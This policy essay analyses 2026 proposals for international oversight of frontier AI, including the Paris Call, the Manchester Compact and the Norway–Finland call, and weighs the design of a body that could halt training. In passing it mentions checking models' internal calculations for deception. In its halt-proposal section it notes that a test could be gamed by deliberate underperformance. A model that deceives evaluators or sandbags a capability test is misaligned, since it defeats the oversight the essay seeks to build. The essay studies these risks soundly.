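Many researchers share a policy aim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for international cooperation and asks governments to require leading developers to report more about their systems. It observes that market incentives were not enough to prevent some prominent incidents of the previous year, even though researchers had long predicted incidents of those kinds and known how to mitigate them. This shared aim is close to what Haas meant by a policy enterprise, though the paper focuses more on what researchers want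 to know than on how governments should act on the findings.

AI experts as a whole therefore do not form an epistemic community. They do not even fit Haas's description of a profession, since they seem to agree more on values than on causes. The researchers behind the Singapore text and the International AI Safety Report come closer. They share a concern about loss of control, believe that current training methods can cause it, and want independent testing. Haas expected members of a true epistemic community to leave the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, but it is unknown whether these researchers would.

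Politicians have sometimes overlooked these divisions. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war, and many leading researchers signed it. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps towards global governance of AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises him for presenting the statement as the experts' uniform view when they were deeply divided. The researchers who signed had agreed only to that sentence. Guterres may still have been right to act, because a serious risk can justify precautions even if experts disagree about its size.

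### Who is absent, and what companies control

The evaluation network has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America or the Middle East. India is not a member, though it hosted an AI summit in February 2026 at which the network planned to meet. The UN panel reports that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. The panel's own membership partly remedies this, because a member from Burkina Faso or Saint Kitts and Nevis can object to a finding before publication.

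Drawing members from more countries does not solve the problem Baker raises, because the panel's members are scientists and other specialists who serve as individuals. None of them represents call-centre workers or parents, although the report covers both jobs and children. The evidence is also uneven, since most studies of AI's economic effects concern rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. A member from Senegal may know that farming families there use AI differently, but the panel can assess only existing research.

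Some experts are also missing from the expert world. An interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* said of one conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together that "the safety groups have money and presence". That is one person's impression, but it fits what Littoz-Monnet and her colleagues found about money and evidence in other fields.

Companies took part in the San Diego talks that produced the network's consensus, and they joined civil society organisations at the Seoul meeting. Their influence over what evidence is available is probably more important. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some leading companies hold back models that exceed certain levels of risk, but they set those levels themselves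 and nobody outside verifies them. In 2025 private companies produced 91% of notable AI models, so a panel studying the most advanced systems has few other sources of evidence.

Developers accept outside testing under certain conditions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, says third-party assessment can bring valuable expertise "when implemented in appropriate contexts". It says the right mix of internal and outside assessment depends on factors such as how close a model is to a dangerous capability and how much expertise the company already has. This is partly reasonable, since a weak model needs less scrutiny than a strong one. But the company is usually the first to know how strong its model is. If it also decides when outsiders may test the model, it can underestimate the danger without finding out.

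The UN panel compares AI with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine to common standards. AI assessors would need access to a model's internal calculations as well as the ability to type questions into it, because some newer methods involve checking those calculations for signs of deception. For a closed model, only the developer can grant that access.

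## What each view asks of a body that would oversee advanced AI

No international body can yet make a developer open a closed model to outside examiners. In the second half of 2026, governments and the United Nations put forward several plans for closer oversight. Most would have countries share information and agree on standards, but they include little detail about what would happen if a company or government refused.

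### The plans of 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security goes into the most detail. Six national leaders and the heads of ten AI companies signed it on 9 November, after a meeting called by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, drawing on the work of the AI evaluation network. They also promised to put non-sensitive test results in a public repository and warn one another of serious incidents. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to build in ways to interrupt them. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable and no sanctions. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's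 *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, although the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the summit Britain hosts in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

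On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risks within a year (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also wanted independent oversight. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). It would help countries build their own safety institutions. The UN Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a forum for governments to discuss these issues.

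The leaders of Norway and Finland made the most far-reaching request. In President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they and other leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed. The text is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

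The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has proposed a "network of networks", which would connect existing bodies instead of putting one new organisation above them.

| Plan | Share information | Set standards | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Yes: incidents and non-sensitive test results | Yes: a common framework for evaluation | No sanctions, though Macron wants to tie market access to it |
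| Manchester Compact | Yes: risks and incidents | Yes: British proposals to come first | Independent checks, but no stated penalty |
| Guterres's framework | Yes: serious incidents across borders | Yes: compatible national approaches, not one model | Independent oversight, with powers still undefined |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes | No | No |
| Norway–Finland call | Yes: serious incidents | Yes: through a possible new institution | Verification, but no stated penalty |
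| Network of networks | Yes | Yes: by coordinating existing bodies | No |

### Four designs for the same body

The four views of networks lead to different designs. Slaughter and Haas have confidence in expert cooperation, which favours a body of skilled officials who can learn from one another. Verdier describes what powerful states and companies do without recommending it, so the second column below lists what a body would need to work if he is right. The third column follows from the objections of Baker, Kennedy and Tsingou, and the last from global administrative law and Buchanan and Keohane's standard for judging institutions.

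| Design choice | Networks solve problems | Power and industry decide | Closed expertise lacks legitimacy | Fair procedures can supply legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Capable testing institutes and regulators | The United States and China, or enough large markets to make staying out costly | Also people who speak for workers, parents and countries that buy AI | Anyone who meets published criteria |
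| Access to models | Deep access for technical staff, in confidence | A legal duty in the developer's home country | Access for critical researchers too, with public funding | Written rules, and reasons for every refusal |
| Decision rule | Consensus, with freedom to diverge for good reasons | Consent of the states that host developers | Elected politicians decide questions of value | A rule fixed in advance, and written reasons |
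| Record of dissent | Shared among members so that they can learn from it | Each government's and company's position before talks begin | Public minority reports, including objections to the question itself | Public dissents, with replies |
| Publication | Methods and lessons | Lobbying contacts, funding and early access to drafts | Rejected options and value choices, in plain language | Drafts, evidence and reasons, with narrow exceptions |
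| Outside challenge | Review by other institutes and by parliaments at home | Challengers with money that does not come from the industry | A right for affected people to put options on the agenda | Complaints to an independent reviewer, with a deadline for the answer |
| Review dates | Frequent, as evidence changes | Fixed in advance, with rules staying in force meanwhile | Fixed for rules and rejected options alike | Published, with an assessment of results |

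Some of these demands conflict, but others are compatible. Publishing dissents would serve both the critics of closed expertise and the defenders of fair procedure. A record of what companies asked for would also help researchers find out whether the companies got it.

How much to keep secret is the hardest question for a body that would oversee advanced AI. A report on how a model helped someone design a pathogen could help someone else do the same, and officials may speak more frankly in private. But a network that publishes only its consensus hides any disagreement among its members. The Paris Call would publish results that are not sensitive, so it matters who decides what is sensitive. A developer with that power could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous.

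A better arrangement would give full access to a few reviewers who work for neither the developer nor its home government. If they withheld 12 of a company's 40 test results, for example, they would publish that number, the type of risk each withheld result concerned, and a date for reconsidering them. This would meet most of Buchanan and Keohane's requirements. It would satisfy Baker less because the reviewers would be another small group of insiders, so their appointment would also need public scrutiny.

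The more inclusive a body is, the harder it is for it to act quickly. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham said the world could not wait for the 2027 summit. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every six months, it will grow sixteenfold during a two-year negotiation, and the resulting standard will be based on the older agents. Ten well-staffed institutes could probably agree on a standard in a few months.

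But most countries have no such institute. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Guterres wants a fund of about $3 billion to build expertise, but the closing declaration of his summit in Barbados named no donors for it, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. A small group could issue a provisional standard that would lapse after a year unless the wider membership confirmed it. The group would have to publish the alternatives it had rejected, or the other members would get involved too late to change much, as smaller banks did with Basel II.

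Adding civil society groups as members does not by itself widen the discussion much. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists four that signed the Paris Call: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. The first three work on AI safety and the last is a French foreign policy institute, so Baker would ask who represented call-centre workers.

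Two views also conflict over the decision rule. In a body of 50 states, two of which host nearly all the leading developers, a simple majority of 26 could pass a rule that both hosts would ignore. Under unanimity, any state could block a rule. The body could instead require both hosts and at least 25 of the other 48 states to agree. Either host could still block a rule, but it would have to do so openly, and the two together could not impose one on the rest.

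Even the design of review dates can affect which rules survive. If rules lapse unless members renew them, a company that dislikes a rule only has to delay its renewal, which Verdier's account suggests will be easier once the public has lost interest. If rules stay in force until members change them, an outdated one may last for decades, as the risk weights for bank loans have. For permanent standards, it seems better to require a public review while the rule remains in force, provided that members also reconsider the options they rejected.

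### A proposal to halt training

Burnham stressed the danger that AI may soon build better AI with little or no human involvement. Suppose a government responds by proposing that developers be required to halt the training of any model that can complete 80% of a standard set of AI research tasks unaided, and be allowed to resume only when independent evaluators are satisfied that the developers can control it. The outcome would depend on which body the government took the proposal to.

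| Kind of body | Setting the agenda | Weighing the evidence | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of testing institutes | Reframes it as a question of how to measure research ability | Admits that question and designs a test | Drops the halt as outside its task |
| Expert panel | Admits it if enough research exists to assess | Reframes it as one option among several, with likely effects | Drops any recommendation |
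| Coalition of governments and companies | Reframes it as a duty to be able to switch models off | Relies on what developers agree to supply | Leaves each developer to choose when to stop |
| Summit of major governments | Admits it if a member insists | Reframes it as a principle of human control | Drops the halt if a great power objects |
| Treaty body with thresholds | Admits it automatically when a model nears the threshold | Sends inspectors to verify the score | Adopts, narrows or rejects it by vote |

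The testing institutes would make the proposal more workable without ever discussing whether to halt training. They would find, for instance, that the test needs many tasks, because a model whose true success rate is 78% would score above 80% about three times in ten on 100 tasks, but only about once in a hundred on 2,500. They would also find that models have to be tested at intervals during training, because a test at the end comes too late to halt it, and that somebody other than the developer has to run the test, because a developer could get a low score by not trying very hard. However, a minister who read only the network's guidance would not learn that it could support a halt.

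An expert panel could describe how much a halt would probably reduce the danger, what benefits it would probably delay, and how easily a developer could evade it. But a panel might leave a halt off its list of options, since the UN AI Panel's list of ways to govern AI did not mention a pause. A panel could correct for this without recommending anything by publishing the options it had considered and left out.

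In a coalition that includes companies, the proposed halt would probably turn into something that only sounds similar. Signatories of the Paris Call promised mechanisms for interrupting their models. Such a mechanism stops a model that is already running, whereas a halt would stop a company from finishing a more capable one. A developer could therefore keep its promise without slowing down. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, also wants such a mechanism as a condition of buying an AI system. It would give her government some control over the system it bought, but none over what developers trained next.

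The organisers of the Norway–Finland call chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). They dropped the option before anyone could vote on it, although they did propose a new international institution. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, hoped that the United States and China would eventually join, so the organisers may have left it out to avoid deterring them. They may equally have thought a pause was a bad idea, since they said they wanted to manage the risks without discouraging progress. Early drafts and correspondence might show which explanation is right.

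Experts did not rule this option out. In the summer of 2026, 1,367 researchers and engineers at leading AI laboratories signed a letter on the danger of losing control. Newsbomb's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα μπορούσε να προκαλέσει παγκόσμια οικονομική ύφεση* reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, included measures to manage the pace of development among his principles for legislation. Neither called for this particular halt, but people inside the industry had raised an option that ministers then left out, whereas in Haas's account experts discard options before ministers see them.

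A treaty body with thresholds would at least guarantee that a halt was discussed, because a model's test score would put it on the agenda even if no government proposed it. Countries would therefore argue about where to set the threshold. A country that opposed any halt could accept the principle but insist on 98% instead of 80%, so that no model would reach the threshold for some time. The body would need to publish the reasons for the number and the alternatives to it, since the number would determine most of the policy, much as the table of risk weights did for the Basel Committee.

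### How far banking and climate are a guide

Very few companies train the most advanced AI models. This should make oversight easier than in banking, where rules have to cover thousands of firms, or in climate, where almost everyone burns fuel. Inspectors could visit every developer, but one company's refusal to cooperate would matter far more. An evaluator with only five developers to study also has little basis for comparison, whereas a bank supervisor can compare dozens of similar banks and notice an unusual one. These companies are an extreme case of the small groups that Moravcsik expected to lobby hardest, so the lessons from Basel II about early access and unequal influence are even more relevant to AI.

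The Basel Committee took five years to replace its first accord, and the climate panel takes several years over each round of reports. Those timetables would be too slow for AI models that developers replace every few months. A body for AI could still copy the habit of settling principles slowly and technical details quickly. For instance, a treaty could require that evaluators have access, and a committee that meets every month could choose the tests.

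Experts in the three fields get their information in different ways. Climate scientists can measure the air without asking an oil company. Banks hold private information, but supervisors have legal powers to inspect their books. Most AI evaluators depend on what developers choose to provide, and the developer's home government can also interfere. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, SecurityWeek reported. Foreign evaluators would presumably have lost access too. Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger, but called the decision "strictly nationalist". An AI body therefore needs the power to inspect more urgently than it needs the climate panel's method of assessing published research. Bank supervisors had that power before they formed a network.

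Banking networks have begun to deal with AI. By April 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, was collecting its members' information on the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). In August the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked countries to support the safe release of models as a priority (FSB, 2026). Because the board already existed, it could take up the subject without a treaty or a new secretariat. But it deals with finance, so it could only ask others to act on the models themselves.

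The rivalry between the United States and China is the greatest difference between overseeing AI and regulating banks. In 1987 the United States and Britain wanted a common capital standard and controlled markets that foreign banks needed. Today the United States, which has the most advanced AI developers, is the main objector. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες* reports that President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI. It adds that the countries pressing hardest for safeguards mostly use AI rather than host its leading companies.

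Macron's idea of tying market access to the Paris Call would put pressure on developers through the countries that buy from them. This might work on a company that earned $40 billion a year in the signatory countries, since it would do better to comply if compliance cost it $10 billion. The threat weakens if those countries' hospitals and banks cannot manage without the company's models, and it fails if the US government forbids the company to cooperate. The offshore centres that the Financial Action Task Force threatened in the early 2000s had no comparable government protecting them.

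In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) studied 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that their passages on AI never used the language of race or rivalry. Turobov offers this as evidence against the idea that an arms race is inevitable.

The document is weak evidence of how governments behave, because officials draft such texts by consensus and would remove hostile wording whatever their governments were doing at home. It does suggest that the G20 could agree on a cooperative text in Manchester, though perhaps one too general to bind anybody. According to a Berliner Zeitung headline, the two powers are also setting up an AI hotline, which would help in an emergency even if they agreed on nothing else.

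Climate politics shows a risk of the opposite approach, inviting everyone. allAfrica's *Guterres Laments COP31 Outcome, Urges Climate Justice From Barbados* reports that the COP31 climate talks in Antalya ended in November 2026 without an overarching agreement. Membership in the talks had been nearly universal for three decades.

Capital controls and macroprudential regulation became respectable after financial crises, when insiders had an alternative ready. Governments should likewise work out in advance how they would halt AI training. Waiting for a crisis to make a halt acceptable could be dangerous, though. Countries recovered from the crash of 2008, but if the researchers who fear a loss of control are right, the first severe AI crisis might leave nobody able to learn from it.

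### A treaty body or a looser network

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre compares his proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The case for such a treaty body rests on the temptation to cheat. If all other developers stop at a threshold, one that secretly continues gains the most. If secret training is worth $10 billion to a company and the penalty is $40 billion, inspectors need a better than 25% chance of catching it to make cheating unprofitable on average. Without a penalty, even certain detection would not be enough. A transgovernmental network can reassure governments that would stop if others did, but it can do little about those that would continue regardless.

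A treaty would have democratic advantages too. In many countries the legislature would have to approve it, so officials could not commit the public without anyone noticing. Small states would have a vote and a right to information instead of an invitation that larger ones could withdraw. A developer that wanted to be careful would no longer fear losing to a less careful rival.

AI would be harder to inspect than uranium, because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it like any other file. But training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and visit. The political obstacle is larger. A treaty without the United States and China would miss most of the activity it was meant to cover, and one weak enough for both to sign might give official approval to what companies were already doing. The treaty would also be hard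 to amend.

One argument for a looser network is that it already exists. The AI evaluation network includes the United States, despite the president's hostility to global rules, and its institutes can revise a test without waiting for 50 parliaments. If one country leaves, the rest can continue. Members can also try different approaches and compare the results, which is valuable when nobody knows which safeguards work. A treaty that fixed today's safety techniques in law could do harm. In the letter that prompted Burnham's warning, Britain's institute said there was no reliable evidence that current techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

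A network can also put pressure on its members. IOSCO's memorandum on sharing evidence was not binding, but IOSCO checked each applicant's laws before admitting it, and enforcement changed. An AI network could likewise admit only countries whose laws let evaluators into their developers' laboratories. Expulsion would then hurt members that rely on one another's test results.

The weakness is that IOSCO's members mostly wanted to catch the same fraudsters, while the host country would lose money from a halt and perhaps its lead over its rival. Networks also depend on budgets and political support at home. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's funding at about $10 million a year, an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Britain can therefore write the better test, but the United States can still decide whether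 anyone runs it on the most advanced models.

Governments could combine a short treaty with a transgovernmental network. The treaty would cover only what needs legal force: access for evaluators, reports of serious incidents, and a compulsory meeting when a model crosses a threshold. The network would write and update the tests. Stubb would prefer a UN agency but has left the form open so that suspicion of the UN does not defeat the idea. The treaty would still need both great powers to join, so the combined design postpones the main difficulty without removing it.

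Before they negotiate, governments can learn something about whether they need a network or a body with legal powers. The signatories of the Paris Call have promised access to evaluators, and some of their models will presumably do badly in a test just before a planned release. If developers let the evaluators finish and publish, and delay the release when the results are bad, voluntary cooperation will have worked even when it went against the developers' interests. If developers or a home government withdraw access at that point, a network will have no way to restore it, and the case for legal powers will be much stronger.
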